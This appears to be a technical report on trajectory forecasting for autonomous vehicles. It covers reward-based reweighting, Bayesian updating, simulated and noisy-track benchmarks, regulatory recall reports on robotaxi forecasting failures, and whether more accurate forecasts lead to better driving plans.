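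The advantage also depends on the simulated traffic. When the other cars followed a simple car-following rule, BIBeR scored lower than SPDM on all four benchmarks in the comparison, including the lane changes (81.17 against 84.07). Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a forecaster trained on human driving cannot reliably predict such cars. They tested a version that first uses constant-velocity predictions to filter the ego vehicle's candidates. In the same traffic, this version scored 84.53 on the lane changes, slightly more than SPDM.

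#### Constant velocity at 0.1 seconds

Constant-velocity predictions were more accurate than LAformer's at 0.1 seconds, though by a smaller margin with learned traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this horizon the most important because the simulator replans ten times a second. But LAformer predicts a position only every half second, so its prediction at 0.1 seconds is interpolated. Also, a car braking at 3 m/s² is only 1.5 cm behind its constant-velocity position after 0.1 seconds. The result is therefore weak evidence of which forecast is better over the several seconds of a merge.

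#### Marginal and joint forecasts

Replacing LAformer with a joint forecaster lowered the score on all four benchmarks tested, for example from 89.79 to 81.85 on routine scenes with rule-based traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that a joint forecast fixes one way of resolving the conflict, while marginal forecasts let BIBeR find a better one. The test does not show that joint forecasts are generally worse for this purpose, because the two forecasters also have different network designs and the joint one lacked some of its original interaction stages.

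#### Rounds of reweighting

On a random selection of scenes with rule-based traffic, BIBeR scored 61.88 before any reweighting, 89.89 after one round and 90.92 after ten. Most of the increase after the first round has little to do with interaction. Before that round, all the ego vehicle's candidates have equal weight, and the software happens to select a very cautious one. It also doesn't take progress and comfort into account until the first round.

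The ego vehicle is first in the update order, so other vehicles' responses to it can affect its choice only from the second round onwards. The rounds after the first add about one point in total. In tests on more benchmarks, Distelzweig and colleagues found that two rounds performed about as well as ten.

When the ego vehicle updated last, it adapted to the others instead of the others adapting to it, and performance dropped significantly. The update order thus helps determine which vehicle gives way, much like the choice of leader in a Stackelberg game.

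Ten rounds took 257 ms, too long for a planner that must update every 100 ms. One round took 183 ms, so other parts of the system take most of the time. Distelzweig and colleagues expect a more efficient implementation to be fast enough.

#### Effect of the confidence score

Using the confidence score improved the time-to-collision results, especially in the lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other measures. Repeated reweighting may explain why it made so little difference. If the rewards stay the same, ten rounds at a confidence of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at full confidence and bring B's probability of yielding to 0.913. Ten rounds at a confidence of 0.5 would bring it to 0.99997. The confidence score therefore slows the reweighting but limits the final result only because the software stops after a fixed number of rounds.

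### What the reweighting assumes

#### Rewards that engineers set by hand

BIBeR's reward for the other drivers penalizes only collisions and passing too close, by 1.5 each. Progress and comfort count only for the ego vehicle. In the merge, B's driver therefore loses no reward by braking, so any reluctance to yield has to come from the original forecast.

This omission can reverse the direction of an update. The bold driver from the earlier example has a reward of −1 for yielding and −0.5 for holding speed in front of a merging car. At full confidence, one update lowers the probability of yielding from 0.587 to 0.46. If the reward includes only the dislike of close cars, yielding scores 0 and holding speed scores −0.5, and the same update raises the probability of yielding to 0.70.

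Distelzweig and colleagues report that changing the reward weights within reasonable limits had little effect on driving scores. This is some evidence that the planner does not depend on exact weights. The scores measure how well the ego vehicle drove, so they do not test whether the rewards describe other drivers correctly.

#### Candidates that never change

Multiplying probabilities by an exponential cannot add a trajectory that the forecaster left out. If all five of LAformer's trajectories for B keep its speed constant, BIBeR cannot predict that B will yield, however large the reward for yielding. Lidard and colleagues' formula has the same limitation, because any action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Reweighting can correct how a forecaster's trajectories are ranked, but the range of behavior they cover still depends on how engineers trained the forecaster.

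#### Reading the result as a probability

Reweighting with rewards produces a number between 0 and 1, but this number is not necessarily the chance that B will yield. In BIBeR, it depends on the number of rounds, which has nothing to do with B's driver. Distelzweig and colleagues found that the distributions became more concentrated with each round, which they interpret as convergence on one outcome. Repeatedly multiplying by the same rewards would have this effect even if the outcome were wrong.

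The update can also count a driver's motives twice. Drivers in the recordings already avoided close cars, so a forecaster trained on them has partly learned this behaviour. Suppose it correctly predicts that B yields to a merging car with probability 0.88. Applying the rewards of −1 and −3 at full confidence would raise this to 0.98, even though the 0.88 already reflected the driver's wish to avoid a collision. The risk is smaller if the forecaster hasn't accounted for the ego vehicle's plan, which may be another reason marginal forecasts worked better.

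*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula, used to train language models with rewards, as a Bayesian update. The original model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward takes the place of evidence. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) studies when such an interpretation is literally true. For it to be so, the change in behaviour must come from information that actually arrives, within a single probability model.

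In such a model, the updated probabilities, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, must average to the starting probability. Suppose the outcome is whether the ego vehicle merges or waits. Full-confidence updates change B's probability of yielding from 0.587 to 0.913 if the ego vehicle merges and to 0.344 if it waits. These average to 0.587 only if cars merge in 43% of such encounters. If recorded drivers merge much more or less often, the starting forecast and the rewards cannot both be right. Even if the recorded merge rate matches, the ego vehicle's choice to merge may have a different effect from the merges in the recordings, which often followed a signal from the other driver.

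### Other ways to combine them

BIBeR bases its confidence on how well earlier forecasts worked. Liu and colleagues instead reduce the influence of rewards as a vehicle gets closer to other vehicles or obstacles. In their game, the penalty weight rises from 0.5 for an isolated vehicle to 5 for one about to touch another vehicle or an obstacle. Dividing a reward by a penalty weight of 5 has the same effect as multiplying it by a confidence of 0.2. If B has a reference probability of 0.3 of yielding and the ego vehicle merges, raising the weight from 0.5 to 5 would lower the forecast probability that B yields from 0.96 to 0.39.

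In 50 simulated trials of a five-vehicle ramp merge, Liu and colleagues counted no collisions when the penalty weight was adjusted, compared with one when it was fixed. A difference of one collision is weak evidence for the adjustment. The distance setting in their formula is 1.0. If this is in metres, two cars side by side in adjacent lanes, 3.5 m apart, would have a penalty weight of only 0.51, and the adjustment would have almost no effect until the cars nearly touched.

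*Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward before the neural network makes its forecast. Like the same group's earlier *GoIRL*, it samples routes across a grid of learned rewards, and the network turns them into trajectories with probabilities. The reward never multiplies the final probabilities, so the network can learn from the recordings how much to rely on the reward.

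On validation data from the original Argoverse benchmark, removing the reward stage raised the final error of the closest of six predicted trajectories from 1.01 m to 2.19 m. The average penalty for poor probabilities rose from 0.594 to 0.694, the same as if all six trajectories were given equal probability. However, the network without its reward stage is a weak baseline. On the test set, HiVT, a forecaster that does not use rewards, had a slightly lower final error than the full system, at 1.17 m against 1.20 m. The full system assigned better probabilities, with a penalty of 0.622 against HiVT's 0.673.

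Pei and colleagues also made three-second forecasts after training the reward stage on either three or six seconds of each recorded path. Training on six seconds reduced the penalty for poor probabilities from 0.617 to 0.603 but hardly changed the final error. This suggests that the reward stage mainly helps the network judge which manoeuvre a driver has begun, since the later part of the path often makes that clear.

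*GoIRL*, by contrast, multiplies two probabilities for each trajectory. One comes from a neural network, and the other is the share of reward-based sample routes that lead to that trajectory. Pei and colleagues report that including the second probability reduced the average penalty from 0.631 to 0.623. The product has the same weakness as BIBeR's update, because both probabilities come from the same recordings. If each source gives B a 0.7 probability of yielding, their rescaled product is 0.84. That increase would be justified if the two probabilities were based on independent evidence about B's driver, but here they may reflect the same evidence.

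## Wrong assumptions, noisy tracks and unfamiliar traffic

Combining two methods helps little if both make the same mistake about drivers. Recorded traffic rarely exposes such mistakes, because researchers don't know what the recorded drivers wanted or could see. In a simulation, researchers can program a driver, then change the driver without changing the forecaster's assumptions.

### Merging ahead of a simulated driver

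Swamy, Schulz and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019). The ego vehicle drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A simulated driver starts behind it, in the middle or left lane. The ego vehicle scores best if it moves into the left lane in front of this driver, who then has to slow down. It can also wait for the driver to pass, which is safe but reduces its progress.

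The study compares three kinds of software. The reward-based model assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as progress and distance from other cars, and estimates the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The neural forecaster is a small network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent motion and the ego vehicle's plan. The model-free learner finds by trial and error which actions earn the ego vehicle a high score, without making a forecast.

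In the first experiment, the simulated driver fits the reward-based model's assumptions exactly. The driver's reward depends on the same features as the model's, and the driver receives the ego vehicle's plan in advance, so the results show the best this model could do. Before the comparison, Swamy and colleagues trained both the reward-based model and the neural forecaster on recordings of the driver alone on the road.

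| Software | Further training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model | The ego vehicle passing near the driver at constant speed | Tried to merge ahead from the start and improved with data |
| Neural forecaster | The same | Kept merging behind |
| Neural forecaster | Its own drives, with repeated retraining | Kept merging behind |
| Neural forecaster | Its own drives, plus drives by a planner that knew the driver exactly | Caught up, with about ten times as much data |
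| Model-free learner | Its own trial and error | Fell well short, even with several orders of magnitude more data |

The neural forecaster's second failure is the most surprising, because in that test it could learn from its own encounters with the driver. At first it predicted that the driver would barely react, so the ego vehicle merged behind, and the new recordings never showed how the driver would respond to a car merging in front. The same problem arises when the ego vehicle keeps waiting for car B and never gets to observe whether B would have yielded.

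More data of the wrong kind also does not stop a forecaster's errors from compounding. As the forecaster predicts one step after another, each mistake leads to situations that its training data did not cover. If its error rate on familiar data is ε, its errors over T steps can grow in proportion to ε × T², so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the error.

The version in the fourth row of the table avoids both problems by including examples of successful merges. A designer could not collect these examples the same way on a real road, because that requires a planner that already knows how the driver will react. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might serve instead. They describe the fourth-row version inconsistently, saying that it reaches the reward-based model's score but also, when they describe the plotted trajectories, that it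 waits on average for the driver to pass.

The reward-based model's early success was partly due to its starting settings. Driving on an empty road gives no information about how much a driver dislikes close cars, yet the model finished that training with a penalty for closeness, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a merging car. As with other ambiguous rewards, a different value for this penalty would have fitted the recordings equally well. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with different starting settings, and no reactions in the later data, the model would have done no better than the neural forecaster.

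### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver in eight ways and retrained the models for each. With little training data, the reward-based model did better for every altered driver. With enough data, the neural forecaster matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

They also tested transfer, by running models trained on the original driver against the altered ones without retraining.

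| Altered driver | Result without retraining |
|---|---|
| Short-sighted: plans only one step ahead | Reward-based model better |
| Limited: has half the original limits on acceleration and turning | Reward-based model better |
| Panicking: drives slowly and stops if a car is close behind | Reward-based model better |
| Has blind spots | Reward-based model better |
| Aggressive: wants to be in front of the ego vehicle | Reward-based model better |
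| Dislikes cars in its blind spots | Both about as good as before |
| Overcautious: swerves away if the ego vehicle turns slightly towards its lane | Both about as good as before |

The eighth driver minds a car ahead or behind more than one alongside.

The results with the first three drivers are weak evidence that the reward-based model accounted for the change. All three drive more slowly than the original driver, which makes it easier to merge in front of them, and the reward-based model already tended to merge. It scored even higher with them than with the driver it had learned from. The neural forecaster received unfamiliar inputs and made poor predictions, which led to poor plans.

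#### How a wrong forecast earned a higher score

The reward-based model greatly overestimated how much the aggressive driver would slow down for the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle still merged in front and scored higher than it did with the neural forecaster.

The explanation is that the planner scores only the next few steps. Suppose that, within those steps, merging in front of the aggressive driver gains 2 for progress but loses 3 because the cars come close. With a correct forecast, merging scores −1 and waiting scores 0, so the planner waits. The reward-based model predicts that the driver will make room, which reduces the penalty to 1, so merging appears to score +1 and the planner merges. Being in front then gains another 4 after the planner's horizon ends. The merge scores 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 in total, though a correct forecast would have led the planner to reject it.

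Two errors cancelled out here. The planner undervalued merging because it ignored later progress, but the forecaster made merging look better by overestimating how courteous other drivers would be. A planner with a longer horizon would have chosen to merge given a correct forecast. The same forecasting error would be dangerous where getting too close means a collision. In the merge with car B, mistaking the bold driver for an ordinary one gives an expected penalty of 12 for merging ahead, when the correct value is 62.

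Swamy and colleagues also distinguish useful forecasts from accurate ones, and expect neural forecasters to perform best eventually if they get enough of the right data. They had abandoned an earlier task in which the ego vehicle came up behind a driver to make them move over. Almost any forecast worked there, because most wrong predictions also had the driver leaving the lane. They chose the merge instead because success depended on predicting the driver's reaction. A built-in assumption that drivers want to avoid collisions also helps most in that situation. One simulated task with hypothetical drivers can show how each method fails, but not how often it would fail with real drivers.

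### Noisy tracks

A forecaster can model drivers correctly and still receive wrong positions for their vehicles. A car on the road has to use its sensor readings at the time, but the publishers of most public datasets smooth the tracks afterwards and often combine the views of several vehicles, which hides these errors.

In *Mind the Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) added errors to tracks from the Argoverse 2 benchmark and gave the altered tracks to DeMo++, a neural forecaster that ranked in the benchmark's top ten. For vehicles the ego vehicle could see, the standard deviation of the error was 0.1% of the distance, or 10 cm at 100 m. The ego vehicle knew of hidden or distant vehicles only through radio messages from vehicles or roadside equipment. The researchers gave these vehicles' positions a larger error, which they varied from 0.1 to 2.0 m to represent errors in satellite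 positioning.

| Error in radioed positions | Final error, most probable trajectory | Final error, closest of six | Average error, closest of six | Miss rate, six trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise of either kind | 3.70 m | 1.12 m | 0.61 m | 12.0% |
| 0.1 m | 4.48 m | 1.48 m | 0.95 m | 17.6% |
| 0.5 m | 5.44 m | 1.86 m | 1.30 m | 22.9% |
| 1.0 m | 6.73 m | 2.43 m | 1.76 m | 27.7% |
| 2.0 m | 8.78 m | 3.29 m | 2.37 m | 32.1% |

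The average error of the closest trajectory grew most, to 3.9 times its original value. With the largest noise, the most probable trajectory was about as inaccurate as that of the small network in the earlier Argoverse 2 comparison. That network used only the vehicle's own track and had a final error of 8.25 m. In an example scene, some trajectories left the road, and the one with the highest confidence was often the worst.

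Even the lowest noise level increased the final error of the closest trajectory by a third. That level also introduced sensor noise, so the noise in the radioed positions accounts for only part of the increase.

The larger figures may overstate the danger. Satellite positioning errors usually drift slowly, so a vehicle's successive reported positions are wrong by similar amounts and its apparent speed is nearly right. Salehi and colleagues instead describe random noise that is uncorrelated between time steps. At ten positions per second, independent errors of 1 m make a car appear to jump by about 1.4 m between reports, equivalent to a speed of 14 m/s. The largest errors also apply to distant or hidden vehicles. For a visible car B 50 m away, the same noise model gives an error of only 5 cm.

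Position errors of a few centimetres can still matter, because braking is harder to measure than position. Suppose the software calculates B's braking from three positions half a second apart, each with an error of 10 cm. Together, these produce an error of about 1.0 m/s² in the calculated braking, as large as the difference in braking between yielding and holding speed. If drivers' own braking varies by another 0.5 m/s², observing braking of 0.8 and then 1.4 m/s² should raise the probability that B is yielding from 0.3 to only 0.54. Software that allowed only for the drivers' variation would raise it to 0.98 and merge ahead.

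Engineers can correct this in a forecaster that uses Bayes' rule by raising the assumed noise level. A neural forecaster has no such setting. It learns from its training data how much weight to give a track, and if it trains on clean data, it learns to treat every wobble in the track as the driver's action. Salehi and colleagues therefore call for more realistic datasets.

### Emergency vehicles

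An ambulance may cross a red light or drive between two queues, and the cars around it may pull over or stop where they normally wouldn't. In *SIREN-Bench*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated seven such encounters and tested nine forecasters on them. Seven were published neural networks, which the researchers did not retrain on the new scenes. The other two were a constant-velocity model and the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead.

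The table gives errors over five seconds, averaged over the seven encounters.

| Forecaster | Training data | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | None | 1.44 m | 3.73 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model | None | 1.86 m | 4.45 m |
| DeMo with RealMotion | Argoverse 2 | 1.88 m | 5.42 m |
| EMP-D | Argoverse 2 | 2.01 m | 5.96 m |
| DeMo | Argoverse 2 | 2.01 m | 5.99 m |
| EMP-M | Argoverse 2 | 2.38 m | 6.87 m |
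| CSP | NGSIM highways | 3.05 m | 6.74 m |
| STDAN | NGSIM highways | 4.59 m | 9.64 m |
| BAT | NGSIM highways | 7.08 m | 12.26 m |

No learned forecaster beat a constant-velocity forecast on average. The networks trained on city traffic did better than those trained on highways, which may be because their training data were more like the test traffic. But the city networks also received five seconds of history and the highway networks three, which could also explain the difference.

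Constant velocity may have done well because much of the simulated traffic was slow or steady. Its final error was 3.7 m after five seconds in the simulation, compared with 11.6 m after six seconds on Argoverse 2. The 7,062 scored forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap heavily and come from one episode of 25 to 45 seconds per encounter.

It is hard to say how much of the error the emergency vehicles caused, because the benchmark does not include a replay of the same traffic without an emergency, though the platform can produce one. The forecasters might have done just as badly on ordinary simulated traffic.

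Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to how other drivers respond to the emergency vehicle, but their hardest case raises doubts about this. Seven of the nine forecasters had their largest errors when an emergency vehicle ran a stop sign in front of crossing traffic. The siren was off in that encounter, and the simulator kept the other cars under normal traffic rules with no instruction to make way. The encounter also contributed only 340 forecasts, the fewest of the seven encounters.

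### Construction zones

A construction zone can make the map wrong, which removes one of a neural forecaster's main sources of information. For *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones*, Zhang, Sunesh and colleagues (2026) had 33 people use a steering wheel and pedals to drive through simulated roadworks. They varied the conditions, for instance by adding rain or darkness or removing the warning sign. In one of the three layouts, a person in virtual reality placed traffic cones while the participant drove past. The study produced 1,183 short recordings.

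Zhang and colleagues tested six published forecasters with and without information about the cones and workers at the roadworks. The forecasters predicted the path of the participant's own car over the next five seconds, not the cars around it, so the results bear only indirectly on predicting a vehicle like B. With that information, the average error of the closest of six predicted trajectories fell for all six forecasters, by between 1% and 15%. The final error fell for five and rose by 1% for DeMo.

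Constant velocity had an average error of 7.24 m here, compared with 2.86 m for a simple recurrent network that also returned a single trajectory. The result with emergency vehicles was the reverse. A learned forecaster can cope with unusual traffic if it is trained on enough of it, and one important difference here is that Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on the same simulated roadworks in which they tested them.

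Their own forecaster, WZDrive, had an average error of 1.09 m, compared with 1.18 m for the best published one. It would be less accurate if the ego vehicle used it on other cars, because it receives the participant's steering, throttle and braking, which an observer outside the car cannot measure. When the researchers retrained it without these inputs, the error rose to 1.29 m.

Prediction error depended more on who was driving than on which of the better forecasters was used. Each test used three participants who had taken no part in training. With two other groups of three, WZDrive's average error rose to 1.35 m and 1.50 m, an increase of up to 0.40 m, while its lead over the best published forecaster was less than 0.10 m. Some of the largest errors occurred when drivers collided with the roadworks, when one stopped to look at them, and when one braked hard because a cone entered the road.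 The participants were all between 18 and 34, and hitting a cone in the simulator posed no risk to them.

### Forecasting failures on public roads

Simulated tests cannot reveal situations that nobody thought to simulate. Some of these situations appear in the recall reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Companies usually fix a recalled autonomous vehicle by updating its software.

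On 11 December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, while part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane, where the robotaxis were approaching from behind. The pickup stayed at an angle because its rearmost axle was steered to one side. The first robotaxi predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly and hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and the second robotaxi soon made the same mistake.

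Both collisions happened at low relative speed and hurt nobody. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that neither car had passengers and attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. The recall covered 444 driving systems. Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, but the second collision shows that one rare object can cause the same error in any car running the same software.

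Cruise, another robotaxi company, had reported a different forecasting error the year before. An articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out of a stop in front of one of its cars. The car at first detected both the front and rear sections, but as the bus turned into the lane, the rear section hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and pull the rear section with it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus. The recall covered 300 systems, and a software release about ten weeks earlier had introduced the fault.

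#### Later filings

The clearest recent case of overconfidence is a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 between an empty Zoox robotaxi and a car. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At more than 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane, and plan a path that left it too little time to respond when the car stopped. A driver who creeps forward like this may be about to pull out or may just be trying to see. A planner that allowed for both possibilities would have looked for a path that was safe in either case.

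Wrongly predicting a collision can also cause one. In a chronology for an earlier recall, Zoox reports that in April 2024 a motorcycle passing between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a test vehicle. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Zoox told the regulator that, in its preliminary view, the problem was not a safety defect, but it filed the recall anyway.

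Waymo's recall over school buses was partly due to a forecasting failure. Its cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights had gone off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and an existing rule made it move out of the way. Waymo changed the order of priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus now comes first. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026), the regulator was investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked.

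Other recent recalls do not belong on the list because they do not evidently involve mistakes about where another vehicle would go. Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway construction zones, which Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes to a failure to recognise the zones and a tendency to put avoiding other hazards first. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they entered closed freeway lanes and did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

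Avride tests autonomous cars with a person on board who can take over. Its cars could merge or swerve without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) states that the software carried out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". It does not specify whether the software misjudged the other vehicle's motion or predicted it correctly but planned badly.

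These reports can't show how often forecasts fail. Companies file them after particular incidents, and a bad forecast that causes no more than a needless stop may never appear in one. The reports also rarely describe how the forecasting system works.

### What the towed pickup would have required

Waymo's filing does not describe its forecasting method or the path the software predicted for the pickup. The discussion here of what each of the three approaches would have needed is therefore this report's own analysis, and the numbers are illustrative.

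Suppose the pickup moves at 10 m/s with its body at 20° to the direction of travel. A forecaster that treats vehicles as moving in the direction their bodies point predicts that the pickup will drift 3.4 m sideways every second, and so leave the lane or cross it within about a second. When the pickup does neither, the forecaster repeats the prediction from the new position.

#### Weights

A weighting method would need at least one candidate that ignores which way the pickup is facing, such as constant velocity calculated from its past positions. After 0.1 seconds, the two candidates' predictions are 0.35 m apart. If constant velocity starts with a weight of 0.05, and the loss is the distance error in metres at rate 2, constant velocity has the larger weight after five observations, or half a second.

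The software would have to keep separate weights for each vehicle. Tong and colleagues used one set of weights for all the traffic when they reweighted forecasters across cities, so a single odd vehicle would hardly have changed it. The second robotaxi would also start without the weights the first had learned, and would need its own half second to learn them.

#### Probabilities

A method that uses Bayes' rule would need "under tow" on its list of possibilities, because no intention of a driver in the pickup would explain its motion. Even if "under tow" started with a probability of one in 10,000, seven observations would be enough to make it the most probable explanation, provided the tracked positions had independent errors of 0.2 m. Without "under tow" on the list, a catch-all "other" category would at least prompt the planner to keep its distance.

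A neural forecaster would need examples of badly towed vehicles, or an input format that works without them. Many forecasters describe each track relative to the vehicle's own heading. In that format, a pickup towed backwards down the road at 36 km/h appears to be reversing at that speed, which the training data are unlikely to contain. A joint forecast of the pickup and the tow truck could help, provided the network had learned that one can be attached to the other.

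#### Rewards

A reward-based method would have the most trouble predicting the pickup's motion, because nobody is driving it. Suppose the model assigns a driver a reward of −3 for straddling two lanes and 0 for moving back into one. At precision 1, it predicts that the pickup will straighten up with probability 0.95. If the pickup keeps straddling the lanes, the model can account for this only by treating its driver as careless or as someone who likes straddling lanes. To predict correctly, it would have to assign the reward to the tow truck's driver and treat the pickup as part of that vehicle. It would also have to allow for that driver not noticing or not minding the pickup's position.

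Whether it uses probabilities or rewards, the software first has to recognise that the two trucks are connected. Knowing this kind of connection can also cause errors. Cruise's software recognised that the two sections of the bus were connected, but it relied on the section it could no longer see when the visible one was already slowing down.

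## Whether better forecasts produce better driving

A more accurate forecast improves driving only if the planner uses the forecast, correcting the errors changes which plan it chooses, and the accuracy measure reflects the errors that matter for driving. Any of these conditions can fail. *Closing the Loop* (2025) examines whether the small accuracy gains that researchers report on recorded traffic lead to meaningfully better driving.

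In the merge with car B, a small forecast error can do more harm than a large one. With the earlier penalties, the ego vehicle should merge ahead only if B yields with a probability above 0.9. If the true probability is 0.6 and the forecast is 0.3, the ego vehicle merges behind B, as it would have done with the correct forecast. If the true probability is 0.85 and the forecast is 0.92, it merges ahead, and its expected penalty is 15 instead of the 10 for merging behind.

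### Driving with perfect forecasts

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, replaced planners' forecasts of the ten nearest road users with what those road users would actually do. They used the nuPlan simulator with Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly routine scenes, and interPlan, a set of 80 difficult ones, such as changing lanes in dense traffic.

The planners combine forecasting and planning in different ways. DTPP builds a tree of possible plans, forecasts how other vehicles would respond to each, and ranks the plans with a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning. GameFormer predicts all the vehicles together, then revises each prediction in response to the others. DIPP starts with a neural network's plan and adjusts it to reduce penalties, such as those for discomfort and for getting too close to other vehicles.

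The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 in traffic that reacted to the ego vehicle.

| Planner | Val14, own forecast | Val14, perfect | Val14, none | interPlan, own forecast | interPlan, perfect | interPlan, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer with DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
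| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

Every planner did worse without forecasts, so the planners use them. The size of the drop is less certain because the researchers removed the forecasts by setting them to zero, and a network might treat zeros as real positions. Perfect forecasts raised the Val14 score by at most 1.4 points and lowered the interPlan score of all four planners.

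One possible reason is that the planners learned to work with their own imperfect forecasts. DTPP's reward, for example, was fitted to the output of its own forecaster, and the study does not describe refitting it. DTPP had fewer collisions on interPlan with perfect forecasts, so it must have lost points on other parts of the score.

PDM-Closed avoids this problem because it has no learned parts. It generates 15 candidate plans that follow the lane and scores them assuming that other vehicles keep their velocity. In replayed traffic on Val14, PDM-Closed scored 92.84 with constant-velocity forecasts, 93.80 with perfect ones and 41.07 with none. On routine scenes, a crude forecast therefore provided nearly all the benefit of a perfect one.

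Distelzweig and colleagues suspect that the main limit is the choice of candidate plans. They extended PDM-Closed with candidates that move into other lanes, creating the SPDM generator that BIBeR also uses. With these additions, going from 15 to 60 candidates raised the interPlan score from 42.00 to 63.66 with the same forecasts, while 60 candidates that only followed the lane scored 42.96. Similarly, a perfect forecast that B will yield doesn't help if none of the ego vehicle's candidate plans merges ahead of B.

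### Correcting a forecast inside a neural network

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed forecasts inside three neural networks. One had learned to imitate recorded driving, another had learned by trial and error in simulation, and the third was SMART, which predicts the trajectories of many vehicles together.

The researchers read the networks' internal forecasts with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates something, here a vehicle's future position, from a network's internal numbers. The probes chose among 64 squares, each 12.5 m wide, for times one to four seconds ahead. To change a forecast, the researchers altered the numbers representing the other vehicle:

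new numbers = old numbers + α × average of the probe's weights for the desired squares

Here α sets the strength of the change, and the average is taken over the future times. A second probe then read the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

In some scenes they corrected a wrong forecast and checked whether the plan improved. In others they altered a forecast, for instance by moving another car into the ego vehicle's path, and checked whether the plan adapted.

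| Network | Plan improved after correction | Plan adapted to an altered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 8 of 16 | 28 of 43 |
| Trial and error | 5 of 5 | 32 of 53 |
| SMART | 7 of 13 | 33 of 51 |

Correcting the forecast improved the plan in 20 of 34 cases (59%). This is direct evidence that forecasts affect plans, but the ego vehicle never drove the corrected plans, so the effect on collisions is unknown. The study also shows examples in which a random change to the forecast left the plan unchanged or made it worse, but it gives no count of these cases.

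The probes are also too coarse for many merges. The "yield" and "hold" positions of car B are 2 m apart after two seconds, so they would usually fall in the same square. In the imitation network, the probes for other vehicles had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) below 10%. They detected the approaching car clearly only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it.

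### Why both results can be true

Jeon and colleagues tested whether the forecast affects the plan in a small number of scenes where the forecast was wrong, while Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether perfect forecasts raise the average driving score across all scenes. If a wrong forecast ruined the plan in 2 of every 100 scenes, and correcting it fixed the plan in 59% of those, the average score would rise by only about 1.2 points, even if each fixed scene went from 0 to 100.

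This arithmetic cannot explain why DTPP lost 12 points on interPlan. Perfect forecasts must have made some plans worse, perhaps because those forecasts differed from any the planner had trained on. Jeon and colleagues' corrections may have done less harm because they used directions that already had a meaning inside the network. Retraining the planners on perfect forecasts and letting the ego vehicle drive the corrected plans would test these explanations.

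### Errors that accuracy measures miss

Average displacement error counts a metre of error equally for every vehicle. A forecast that puts B a metre too far back may keep the planner from foreseeing a collision, while the same error for a car two lanes away doesn't affect the plan. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) therefore proposed measures that take the planner into account.

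*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compared forecasters' errors on recorded data with how well two planners drove using them. Average error was a poor guide to driving performance for both planners. The error of the closest of several predicted trajectories was a better guide, but a substantial gap remained between forecasting error and driving performance. The paper also measures error while the ego vehicle is driving, because the vehicle's actions can lead to scenes absent from the recordings.

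A single driving score can also hide errors, and Swamy and colleagues' aggressive driver shows that a worse forecast can even lead to a higher score. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) instead reports collisions and position errors separately at half-second intervals, which shows when a vehicle starts to drift off course.

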